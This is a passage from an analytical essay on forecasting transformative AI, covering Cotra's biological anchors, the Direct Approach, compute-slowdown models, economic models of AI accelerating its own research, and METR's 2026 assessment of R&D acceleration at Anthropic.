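Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020. Her main approach starts from the human brain, which she put at roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. She allowed the model ten times as much, because engineers' designs would probably be less efficient. Going by the proportions of existing neural networks, such a model would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. The compute for training it is then

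training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the compute the model uses per second of its own experience, and P is the number of parameters. K × P^α is the number of examples it has to learn from, with α around 0.8. H is the length of each example, meaning how many seconds the model must act before it finds out how well it did. (This differs from METR's time horizon, which measures the tasks a finished model can do.)

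Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty. A model that learns by predicting text gets feedback at every word, but one learning to run a research project might have to wait months for feedback. She considered values of H from one second to several years plausible, and across that range the median requirement rises from about 10³¹ to about 10³⁸ FLOP.

She added three anchors that bypass this calculation or change part of it, and gave each possibility a weight.

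| Anchor | Weight | Rough training compute with 2020 methods (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Computation in one human lifetime, adjusted upwards | 5% | 10²⁷ |
| Brain-sized network, short examples (seconds to minutes) | 20% | 10³¹ |
| Network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10% | Somewhat above 10³¹ |
| Brain-sized network, medium examples (hours to days) | 30% | 10³⁴ to 10³⁵ |
| Brain-sized network, long examples (months to years) | 15% | 10³⁸ |
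| Computation in all animal brains over evolution | 10% | 10⁴¹ |
| More than any of these | 10% | – |

She also ruled out requirements below 10²³ FLOP and discounted those up to 10²⁷. She reasoned that if so little compute were enough, some company would probably have built such a model already.

For algorithmic progress, she started from Hernandez and Brown's finding that the compute needed for image recognition halved every 16 months, then slowed the rate to a halving every two to three years, or about 1.3× a year. She argued that researchers could aim directly at an image benchmark but could not tune methods for a transformative model that did not exist yet. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, quotes her admission that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main component of her forecasting model.

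Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reports a forecast that gives transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

The retrospective attributes most of the error to the algorithmic estimate. Cotra's model and a 2023 successor by Tom Davidson implied that effective compute would grow about 3.6× a year. The observed rate was 10.7×, the product of 3.6× from compute and 3.0× from algorithms. The low algorithmic rate accounts for roughly three-quarters of the difference in orders of magnitude. At the observed rate, effective compute would grow by twelve orders of magnitude, which the blog takes as the typical distance, in 12 years instead of 22.

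Counting from 2020, those waits end in 2042 and 2032. Cotra's median was later than 2042 because her growth rates fell over time. She expected spending to level off once a training run cost a noticeable share of a large country's output, and she capped the total gain from better algorithms. When the gap is long, much of it has to be closed after growth has slowed.

Astral Codex Ten reports that John Crox put the newer growth rates into Davidson's model in 2025 and got a date of about 2030. But Crox also changed the model's estimate of how much AI research existing systems could already do. The new growth rates alone moved the date from about 2040 to late 2034, so algorithmic progress explains a good deal of the shift, though less than the retrospective suggests.

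Faster growth also makes the choice of anchor less important. The short and long examples are seven orders of magnitude apart, a gap that takes almost 13 years to cover when effective compute grows 3.6× a year and about seven years when it grows 10.7×.

### Requirements taken from a scaling law

The Direct Approach, which Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu proposed in 2023, uses a test of imitation instead of the brain as its reference point. A judge reads a scientific text and tries to tell whether a human expert or a model wrote it. If the judge still cannot tell after reading a whole paper, the model can presumably do the expert's work. Epoch AI built a forecast of transformative AI on this idea.

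Loss enters because it measures how different a model's text is from human text. Each token of human writing shifts an ideal judge's log odds towards the right answer by an average equal to the reducible loss. To go from even odds to 90% confidence, the odds must reach 9 to 1, so

tokens needed by an ideal judge = ln 9 ÷ reducible loss

Human judges need more text than an ideal judge to tell a model's writing from a human's. In Epoch AI's poll of its own staff, the median estimate of this slowdown was a factor of 53. The staff also thought a model would be transformative if a judge needed somewhere between 2,000 and 222,000 tokens to tell the difference, a range they chose with the length of a scientific manuscript in mind. The geometric midpoint of that range is about 21,000 tokens.

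With these central values, an ideal judge would need about 400 tokens, so the reducible loss must be about 0.0055. Under Epoch AI's version of the Chinchilla law, reaching that loss requires around 10³⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI treats this as a soft upper bound, because developers may find a way to automate research that takes less compute than copying human writing almost perfectly. It therefore multiplies the number of orders of magnitude above 10²⁵ FLOP by five-sevenths, which lowers the requirement in this example to about 3 × 10³¹ FLOP.

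This estimate is much less certain than the equations make it look. If a judge needs ten times as many tokens, the reducible loss must be ten times smaller, and the required compute rises by 6.5 orders of magnitude under the scaling law. Even after Epoch AI's adjustment, the increase is 4.7 orders of magnitude, or four years of growth at 15× a year. The range for the number of tokens the judge needs spans a factor of 111, and Epoch AI calls the slowdown factor perhaps the most subjective number in the model.

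Epoch AI also based its rate of algorithmic progress on image recognition, but used a later study that found 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. It multiplied this by a factor for how well the rate carries over to transformative models. The published specification gives that factor a median of about 0.66, which makes the rate roughly 1.8× a year. The model's median date was 2029, with a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2025 and a 10% chance of it coming after 2084. The late dates are partly due to the model's limits on both spending and algorithmic gains.

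The next table applies the simple formula to both requirements. For biological anchors, it covers twelve orders of magnitude, starting from GPT-3's compute in 2020. For the Direct Approach, it runs from GPT-4's 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 to 3 × 10³¹ FLOP. Both calculations have training compute growing 5× a year without limit, so the table's dates are not the ones that either model produced.

| Yearly algorithmic gain | Biological anchors | Direct Approach |
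|---|---|---|
| 1.3× (Cotra's assumption) | 2035 | 2030 |
| 1.8× (the Direct Approach's assumption) | 2033 | 2029 |
| 3× | 2030 | 2028 |
| 10× | 2027 | 2026 |

The last row uses the best guess for the rate of algorithmic progress in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. At that rate, the Direct Approach forecasts transformative AI by a date we have already reached, but transformative AI doesn't exist yet. The Direct Approach's requirement is a loss, so the pretraining rate of 2× to 3× a year fits it better than a rate that includes reasoning training.

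The right rate for biological anchors is harder to choose, because their requirement refers to a level of ability rather than a particular measurement. The choice affects how close AI already is to the anchors. Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in mid-2025, five years after Cotra's report. That is equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 methods if algorithms improved 3× a year, well short of the shortest brain-sized anchor, but 5 × 10³¹ FLOP if they improved 10× a year, which exceeds that anchor.

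### Requirements for methods nobody has invented

The compute needed to build advanced AI with 2020 methods may have little bearing on the compute needed with the methods that eventually produce it. Yudkowsky (2021) makes this objection to Cotra's report in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, using an imagined dialogue with forecasters from several decades. He argues that the date of AGI depends on three things.

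- How much computing power is available, which a forecaster can extrapolate.
- How fast knowledge of AI and cognition advances, which is much harder to measure.
- How much computing power AGI would take at each level of knowledge, about which "we know almost nothing".

Ignorance of any one of them is enough to ruin the forecast. His example is the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 estimated that the brain performs 10¹³ operations per second, predicted that supercomputers would match it by about 2010, and expected strong AI to follow. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, two years early, but strong AI did not arrive with them.

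Yudkowsky thinks comparisons with biology fail because brains and computers use resources so differently. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict AGI for the year when computers could draw 20 watts. He says people see at once that such a prediction would be absurd because they know something about how brains and chips use energy. They know much less about how each uses computation, so the same mistake is easier to miss.

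He adds that the error is predictably an overestimate of the compute needed. An estimate based on re-running evolution, for instance, assumes that the developer has no idea how to design a mind. Since knowledge is rarely lost, later methods should need less compute than estimated.

Cotra accepts much of this last point. Her calculation gives the year when one route becomes affordable, and if somebody finds a cheaper route first, transformative AI comes sooner. On this reading, the compute requirement is a soft upper limit. Cotra also defined her anchors broadly, so that any training run using about the right amount of compute would count, whatever its design. She still used the result as a rough central estimate, because she expected missing data, the need for testing and other obstacles to cause delays that the model left out.

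The limit holds only if the route would work. Yudkowsky doubted that it would, and suspected that the GPT design would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Astral Codex Ten judges that the scaling laws have mostly held since then and that no new paradigm has replaced deep learning. It counts the reasoning models of 2024 as a kink in the trend, not the kind of break Yudkowsky had in mind. But it also judges that one of his arguments has held up well. He argued that if deep learning was going to take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find something faster before then, so the forecast date should be earlier than Cotra's either way.

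*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that this is too generous to the method. It argues that estimating the compute required for AGI is the hard part of the problem, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. It notes that Daniel Kokotajlo praised her model but replaced the biological anchors with his own estimates.

It is too early to say how wrong the requirement was, because nobody has built the system it describes. An error in the requirement is also hard to distinguish from an error in the rate of algorithmic progress. Raising that rate from 1.3× to 3× a year for six years has the same effect on the date as lowering the requirement 150-fold. So when the retrospective corrects the rate and gets a sensible date, it is using hindsight to supply part of what Yudkowsky said nobody could know beforehand. His objection is weaker if advanced AI is only one or two orders of magnitude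 away, because there is less time for an unknown method to replace the current ones, and the forecaster can measure the recent rate instead of guessing it.

### Counting algorithmic progress twice

Trends in time horizons and the ECI already include algorithmic progress, since each year's models do better partly because they use better methods. Extending such a trend assumes that methods will keep improving at the same rate, so a forecaster who then adds algorithmic progress separately counts it twice.

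Suppose each order of magnitude of effective compute adds 10 points to a score, training compute grows 5× a year and algorithms improve 3× a year. The score then rises 11.8 points a year, and a target 50 points away takes 4.3 years. Now suppose a forecaster plots the same scores against training compute alone. Training compute grew by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, so each order of magnitude appears to add 16.8 points. If the forecaster then includes the 3× a year from algorithms, the forecast is that the score will rise 19.8 points a year and reach the target in 2.5 years. This is almost two years too early because the 16.8 points already include the gains from better algorithms, and the forecaster has counted them twice.

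| What the forecaster extends | What the trend contains | Algorithmic progress to add |
|---|---|---|
| Scores against compute, for models trained with the same methods | Compute only | All of it |
| Scores against compute, for models from different years | Compute and some algorithmic progress | Only what the slope has missed |
| Scores against release date | Compute and algorithmic progress | None |

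The middle row is hard to interpret because the amount of algorithmic progress the slope leaves out depends on whether the newer models were also larger, and they usually were.

Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* estimates that effective compute is currently growing about 15× a year. It also raises a similar problem for trends that AI has already sped up. If AI is making research three times as fast, one year of progress would have taken three years without AI's help. A forecaster who multiplies that year's pace by the speed-up from AI counts the speed-up twice.

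### What happens if compute grows more slowly

A trend against release date also doesn't show what would happen if compute growth slowed. If developers stopped increasing their spending, training compute would grow only as fast as chip performance per dollar, about 1.5× a year.

With a gap of 100,000, the wait would then depend heavily on what happened to algorithms.

| Compute growth | Algorithmic gain | Years to wait |
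|---|---|---|
| 5× a year | 3× a year | 4.3 |
| 1.5× a year | 3× a year | 7.7 |
| 1.5× a year | 1.3× a year | 17 |

In the last row, algorithmic progress slows in the same proportion as growth in compute, which falls from 0.70 to 0.18 orders of magnitude a year, about a quarter of its earlier rate. There is good reason to expect some slowing of this kind, because researchers need compute to test new methods, and some of the most important improvements save more compute in larger training runs.

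Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model in which the slowing is fully proportional. It assumes that the time horizon depends only on effective compute. With growth measured in orders of magnitude a year,

growth of time horizon = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

where γ is how strongly the time horizon responds to effective compute. Algorithms improve through experiments, according to an equation that economists use for the production of ideas:

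dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the compute spent on experiments. The exponent λ says how much more experiments help, and β how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by A shows that A's growth rate is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. For that rate to stay constant, A^β has to grow as fast as E^λ, so A grows λ ÷ β times as fast as E in orders of magnitude. If E and C both keep pace with a company's total research compute, the whole expression becomes

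growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth of research compute

Halving the growth of compute then halves the growth of the time horizon. With the paper's estimates of 0.454 for γ and 0.95 for λ ÷ β, the time horizon would double about every 6 months if research compute grew 5× a year, and about every 23 months if it grew 1.5×.

The argument depends on γ staying the same as compute grows. Whitfill and colleagues tested this by comparing large and small models in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose training methods hardly differ within a family. They inferred most of the time horizons from benchmark scores. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the groups, and 95% after they corrected for models trained with an inefficient balance of size and data. The fit is good over about four orders of magnitude, but it comes from only two families and the line bends a little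 at the top. Whitfill and colleagues did not consider the result decisive.

### The projected delays

To forecast dates, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, as reported by The Information. In these projections, spending grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and then more slowly. Whitfill and colleagues assumed that the growth rate for 2029 to 2030 would continue afterwards. If time horizons kept doubling every seven months, as in the past, models would succeed at half of month-long tasks in 2029. The projected slowdown would delay this to 2033. For an 80% success rate on month-long tasks, the delay would be seven years.

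A slowdown delays the more distant milestone more because a smaller share of the progress toward it happens in the fast years. In the invented example, suppose fast growth lasts two more years, at 1.18 orders of magnitude a year, and then drops to 0.30. A 1,000-fold gap then takes 4.2 years to close instead of 2.6, a delay of 1.6 years. A 100,000-fold gap takes 10.9 years instead of 4.3, a delay of more than six years.

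The bend in the data may mean that γ falls as compute grows. If so, the delay in reaching 50% success on week-long tasks would be seven years instead of two. Adding human researchers to the model changes the results little. With OpenAI's staff growth of 1.6× a year, halving the growth of compute would cut the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%.

The model assumes that experiments, rather than human or artificial labour, limit algorithmic progress. It therefore rules out AI accelerating its own development through software alone, and the forecast is meant to hold only until such an acceleration begins.

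Time horizons have also grown much faster than their original trend. At METR's latest doubling time, models would reach month-long tasks by about May 2027 and year-long tasks by mid-2028. Both dates fall before or soon after the slowdown in OpenAI's projection begins. Under the model's assumptions, a slowdown would therefore delay these milestones very little at 50% success, and would matter mainly for higher reliability or for projects lasting several years.

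### Whether compute growth will slow

Spending on training runs cannot keep rising at the recent rate for long. Epoch AI estimated that the largest training run in 2023 cost $61 million. If that cost kept growing 3.5× a year, it would reach $110 billion in 2029 and $390 billion in 2030. Epoch AI's central guess is that no one would spend more than about 0.14% of world output on one run, which by then would be nearly $200 billion. The 80% range for this limit runs from a tenth of that amount to ten times as much, but even the top of the range would delay the end of the trend by less than two years.

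Other evidence points to about the same time. OpenAI projects that growth will slow from around 2028. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* says bottlenecks might slow compute growth around 2030, and advises against extending the trend much beyond tasks that take one work-month. However, it also expects AI to speed up progress by automating parts of AI research.

Growth in reinforcement learning compute may slow earlier. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, OpenAI and Anthropic said in early 2025 that they could not keep increasing this compute at the same pace. Time horizons have nevertheless grown faster since then. Either the companies found ways to keep up the pace, or other improvements drove the growth instead.

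Most of the Claude models of 2026 came from small training runs, so the compute used to train individual models may already be growing more slowly. This does not contradict Whitfill and colleagues' model, which depends on all the compute a company uses for research, including experiments. Anthropic's total research compute could have grown quickly while its training runs stayed small.

The speed-up METR found at Anthropic is harder to fit to the model by Whitfill and colleagues, because growth in training compute did not speed up with it. Under strict proportionality, growth in compute for experiments would have had to speed up a great deal to produce this. METR attributes it to AI helping with the research, an input the model leaves out. If that is right, slower growth in compute would delay advanced AI by less than the model predicts, though AI researchers would still need compute to run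 their experiments.

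## When AI speeds up its own development

The waiting-time formula uses a fixed yearly rate for the growth of algorithmic efficiency. But that growth comes from research, and AI now does part of the research. If better models make researchers more productive, algorithms will improve faster, and a forecast based on the old rate will give too late a date. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines as an AI system designing and developing its own successor without human help. Progress can speed up well before then, while people still direct the work.

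### A simple model of the feedback

The feedback has four steps.

1. A better model does more of the work of AI research, such as writing code, running experiments and analysing results.
2. Researchers get more done in a year.
3. They find better algorithms and data sooner, so A grows faster.
4. Effective compute rises faster, and the next better model arrives earlier.

The gain can shrink because faster coding helps little if a company is short of good ideas, and because extra research yields less once people have found the easy improvements. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Whitfill and Cunningham, 2026) describes a series of simple models of how strong the feedback might be, which the two developed with seven other economists.

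One such model extends the equation for algorithmic progress that Whitfill and colleagues used for compute slowdowns. That equation had experimental compute as its only input. With labour added, it becomes

growth rate of A ∝ L^μ × E^λ ÷ A^β

L is research labour, including work by AI, and μ sets how much that labour helps. The other symbols mean the same as before. E is experimental compute, and β is how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

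Suppose that AI does most of the labour and that L grows as A^φ. Better algorithms increase L because the same chips can run more copies of a model, or a more capable one. Then

growth rate of A ∝ A^(φμ − β) × E^λ

If E stays constant, the outcome depends on whether φμ is larger than β, that is, whether AI's growing contribution outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The table starts with A growing 3× a year and shows how long each further tenfold gain takes.

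| φμ − β | First tenfold gain | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.7 years | 1.1 years | 0.7 years |
| 0 | 2.1 years | 2.1 years | 2.1 years |
| −0.2 | 2.7 years | 4.2 years | 6.7 years |

In the first row, growth would become infinite after about four and a half years. That can't happen, so some limit the equation leaves out would have to take effect before then.

In practice companies keep adding compute. If E grows at a steady rate and φμ is less than β, A eventually settles at a steady rate too:

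growth rate of A = λ × growth rate of E ÷ (β − φμ)

Without AI labour, φμ is zero. If φμ is half of β, the denominator halves and A grows twice as fast, but its growth rate doesn't keep rising. A forecaster therefore can't tell from a doubling in the pace of progress alone whether progress will keep speeding up or stay at the new pace.

### Whether compute limits the speed-up

The model above multiplies labour by compute, so doubling labour always raises output by the same proportion, however scarce compute is. Economists can relax this assumption with an elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If the two inputs have equal weight,

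research output = (½L^ρ + ½E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

When σ is 1, this becomes the square root of L × E. The table shows how much output rises if labour increases and compute stays fixed.

| σ | Labour ×2 | Labour ×10 | Labour ×100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3× | 1.8× | 2.0× |
| 1 | 1.4× | 3.2× | 10× |
| 2 | 1.5× | 4.3× | 30× |

If σ is 0.5, no amount of extra labour can more than double output. But the three rows hardly differ when labour only doubles, so the first few years of AI assistance may provide little evidence about how much a hundredfold increase in labour would raise output.

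Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the staff and compute of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They got conflicting results from two versions of their model. In the first, labour could readily replace compute. In the second, which accounted for the size of the leading models, labour and compute were complements, so extra labour was of little use without extra compute. Model size matters because experiments on larger models need more compute. If a company's compute rises tenfold and its largest model also needs ten times as much, the company can run no more full-size experiments than before.

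The strongest argument for a compute bottleneck is that some improvements show their value only in large training runs. A thousand AI systems working as researchers could propose many ideas, but they would have to share the same few large experiments to test them. They would also need chips to run on. Researchers already seem to have more uses for compute than their chips can support. OpenAI reports that new security rules in August cut the computing capacity for reinforcement learning on its Astra models by 59.2% in a week, and that work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity.

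The counterargument is that good researchers get more out of the same compute by choosing better experiments, catching bugs before a run starts, stopping failing runs early and writing code that uses chips more efficiently. AI could do more of this than any company could afford to hire people to do. The historical data also come from years when labour grew by hiring, so they contain nothing like a hundredfold rise in labour at constant compute. The counterargument is persuasive for modest speed-ups, since companies surely waste some of their compute now, but it is weaker for very large ones, because cutting waste stops helping once little is left.

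In OpenAI's survey, the median researcher valued three months of coding agents at 40% of the team's staff or 30% of its compute. These answers allow a crude estimate of how much labour and compute matter today. If losing 40% of the staff would exactly cancel the agents' benefit, the agents multiply labour by 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7. If losing 30% of the compute would also cancel it, then with σ at 1, compute has a weight of about 0.59 and labour 0.41. The agents would then raise research output by a factor of 1.7^0.41, or about 1.2. The choices were hypothetical, and respondents presumably imagined losing their least productive colleagues first, so the real benefit could be smaller. Still, the answers suggest how a large gain in labour can produce a much smaller gain in research output.

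### Work that AI cannot yet do

Labour has bottlenecks of its own. If AI makes a fraction *f* of a researcher's work *s* times as fast, the overall speed-up is

1 ÷ (1 − f + f ÷ s)

If AI makes 80% of a researcher's work ten times as fast, the researcher gets 3.6 times as much done. The other 20% then takes up 71% of the day. Even if AI did the first 80% instantly, the researcher would get only five times as much done.

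OpenAI expects the least automatable tasks to become the important bottlenecks. To see which tasks these might be, it sorted its agents' output using Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D*, a list of more than 60 research tasks in six categories. Use of the agents grew in every category between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of their output.

The volume of code is easier to measure than research output, but it is an ambiguous guide to it. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), in *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, argues from this that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher gets done. For example, if coding is half the job and the elasticity of substitution (σ) between coding and other work is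 1, eight times as much code means √8, or about 2.8, times as much research.

A strict bottleneck would be hard to reconcile with Anthropic's figure. If every piece of research needed fixed amounts of coding and other work, and each took half the day, coding that took no time would let researchers spend the whole day on the other work. They would then produce twice as much research and twice as much code, not eight times as much. The weak point in this argument is its assumption that each line of code is as useful as before. A commenter on Kwa's note describes a team that now tests more product ideas because coding takes less effort, but finds good ones about as often as it used to. Kwa says that others at METR disagree with his conclusion. *My picture of the present in AI*, written in early 2026, put the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic lower, at 1.4× at the start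 of the year and about 1.6× a few months later.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

Estimates from code and surveys concern the inputs to research, but METR tried to measure the result. It had staff at Anthropic with access to internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and included about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the analysis.

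According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the investigators saw data on training compute, staff numbers, code output and algorithmic efficiency, as well as benchmark scores for unreleased models. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information that it considered too sensitive.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. A milestone three years away at the old pace would be 2.3 years away at 1.3 times that pace and one year away at three times.

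Part of the evidence is the growth of Anthropic's version of the ECI. METR estimates that it has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

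The result also depends on models that outsiders can't test. thezvi notes that with public models alone, one could argue for a single jump with Claude Mythos and no other change in pace. Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 estimated a speed-up of about 1.7, and newer internal models raised the estimate to 1.9. The Indian Express reports that three of these models finished training between July and October.

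METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, because it had Anthropic's own figures, which showed compute still growing but no faster than before. Algorithmic progress must therefore have sped up more than the index did. From April 2024, training compute contributed roughly 0.27 of the 0.69 capability units that the best models gained each year. If Anthropic's progress split the same way, and the total rate rose 1.9-fold while the part from compute stayed the same, the rest would have to grow about 2.5 times as fast.

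METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%. If progress is twice as fast as before, an 80% share means it would have been about 1.2 times as fast without AI's help. METR calls this judgement substantially uncertain and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. Changes in training methods may be one of them. In Epoch AI's analysis of the wider industry, scores for reasoning models jumped when such models first appeared, then rose two to three times as fast as those of other models.

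Anthropic's staff reported much larger gains, estimating in informal polls that the newest internal model made them around 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered this very weak evidence, because people answered quickly and an individual's gain is not the same as the company's. The 12-fold estimate may still be consistent with the 2.5-fold speed-up in algorithms. By the formula for labour and compute, 12 times the labour would raise research output 1.8-fold with σ at 0.5 and 3.5-fold with σ at 1, a range that includes 2.5.

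The investigation changed the minds of people who had expected diminishing returns to prevent this. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and thezvi cites AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's earlier forecast of a speed-up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 during the year. METR saw no sign that algorithms, compute or data would seriously hold back progress over the next 12 months. It is not confident in this finding because its view of these bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information.

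### What Anthropic redacted

Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, according to Bot Mutiny. A forecaster would need this information to estimate β or σ.

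Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions was that the information could help other developers go faster. In KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, McCandlish acknowledges that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but says publishing what drives the speed-up risks "handing out a road map". He agrees with many of METR's conclusions and says it is hard to know exactly how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research.

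The reason is plausible, but it leaves the public relying on METR's judgement. METR disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. It also noted that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. The hidden evidence was open to several interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German reprint of METR's text, includes the admission that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine the evidence.

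### OpenAI's own figures

OpenAI publishes more data about its research, and its figures suggest a smaller change, short of a doubling. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that progress on OpenAI's internal version of the ECI has been 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's figure is 17% higher. The comparison is not a direct test of METR's finding, because Epoch AI's figure covers the whole industry and a period when progress had already sped up. The two versions of the index may also contain different benchmarks.

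The amount of work that OpenAI's agents do has grown far more, from about half an eight-hour agent-workday per researcher per day in May 2026 to 5.7 in October. Agents clearly can't replace researchers one for one. If they could, we would expect an elevenfold rise in agent time to show up in the index. New work by agents may also take months to affect a released model.

OpenAI also asked its researchers where the key ideas in two recent models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea they named, and models helped carry them out. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, Infobae reports that these researchers described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One researcher credited Codex with key insights. Another had the main idea but could not get it to work well until Codex suggested a change.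 Researchers working on later training and on safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models.

These are a few people's recollections, and it's hard to divide the credit for an idea that came out of a conversation. People may also be reluctant to credit a tool with their best work. Even so, the change between two releases about two months apart is notable. If agents begin to supply ideas, they will ease the bottleneck that has so far limited the effect of faster coding. Some of the researchers said agents still lack taste in choosing research and produce poor work that people must review closely. One had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas for long.

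### Tests of research ability

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on open-ended questions, which have no single number to improve. Each agent received the central question of an unpublished paper, so it could not have learned the answer in training, and the paper's authors graded its work. For two papers submitted to NeurIPS, the agents had six days and thousands of dollars of compute. They did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both results. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* contrasts this with the many benchmarks on which agents make progress because success is easy to verify.

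Two cases can't establish a success rate, and authors may prefer research that resembles their own. But the agents' strengths and weaknesses match what OpenAI's researchers describe. The two results are evidence against the idea that agents could already run the whole loop alone. They don't contradict METR's estimate for Anthropic, where people choose the direction and AI speeds up the rest.

The NanoGPT speedrun provides a longer record. It is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the shortest time, so every improvement has a date, an author and a measured effect. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* lists four recent improvements that contributors made with the help of AI systems. Some of the deepest changes came from people, such as the optimiser Muon, which cut training time by 21% in October 2024, from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. AI can sometimes do better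 than people when the target is narrow. TTT-Discover, an AI system, improved a piece of chip code used in the biology model AlphaFold until it was more than 15% better than the best human versions, though experts said its strategy resembled what the best people already did.

Such contests also make it possible to compare agents with people at equal cost. In METR's *Notes*, Tom Cunningham surveys measures of how an agent's performance changes as it spends more. An expenditure horizon is the budget at which agents and people would do equally well. Suppose that an agent cuts the speedrun's time by 3% with $1,000 and 5% with $100,000, while people cut it by 1% and 10% with the same budgets. If each gain grows by a fixed amount with every tenfold increase in spending, the two are equal at about $3,700, and the agent is the better choice only below that budget.

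The growth of this horizon matters more to the feedback loop than an agent's results on a cheap task. Agents that are cost-effective only for small improvements would free researchers' time, but a company spending millions to find an advance comparable to the Muon optimizer would still depend on people.

### Measuring the speed-up with benchmarks

METR's main published measure of Anthropic's acceleration is an index of benchmark scores. Such scores can rise faster than the ability to do real work, so the index shares this problem with the forecasts it might be used to correct. METR also notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

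AI helps most with research problems where a program can check the answer, and the index consists mainly of such problems. AI might therefore double the index's growth rate while improving much more slowly at choosing experiments and judging results. A forecaster who used the index to estimate how much AI speeds up its own development would then assume that AI was getting better at everything research requires, and would predict further acceleration. The next set of benchmark scores might seem to confirm that prediction even if the hard parts of research had barely changed.

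The spacing of the scale is another weakness. A claim that progress has doubled assumes that ten points at the top of the index represent the same improvement as ten points lower down. Converting the growth into algorithmic efficiency shows how much this assumption matters. The best models' gains after April 2024 correspond to algorithmic progress of about 12× a year. By the same method, a 1.4-fold acceleration implies about 60× a year, and a 1.9-fold one almost 500×. A 500-fold yearly saving in compute is hard to believe, though algorithms may have improved very fast on some tasks. The conversion, which comes from older Meta models without reasoning training, probably no longer works for models like these.

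The bias may not always exaggerate progress, since METR also found signs that its index had sometimes understated the growth of real-world effects. OpenAI's pretraining loss is one useful source of evidence from outside the benchmarks, and thezvi thinks its steep fall during 2026 should increase confidence that progress is accelerating. Loss doesn't depend on a choice of test questions, so it avoids much of the circularity. But larger models and more data also lower it, so it can't show how much AI contributed.

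Revenue is an even less direct test of whether AI is speeding up its own development. Todd (2026) calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2× in 2024 and 4.7× in 2025, and was growing at a yearly rate of 8× in 2026. Much of this acceleration comes from the changing mix of companies. Anthropic has been growing about 10× a year and OpenAI 3× to 4×, so total growth speeds up as Anthropic's share rises, even if neither company grows any faster than before. Revenue also pays for more compute, which gives better models a second way to speed up the development of their successors. This would still work if experiments turned out to be the bottleneck.

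## How past forecasts have fared

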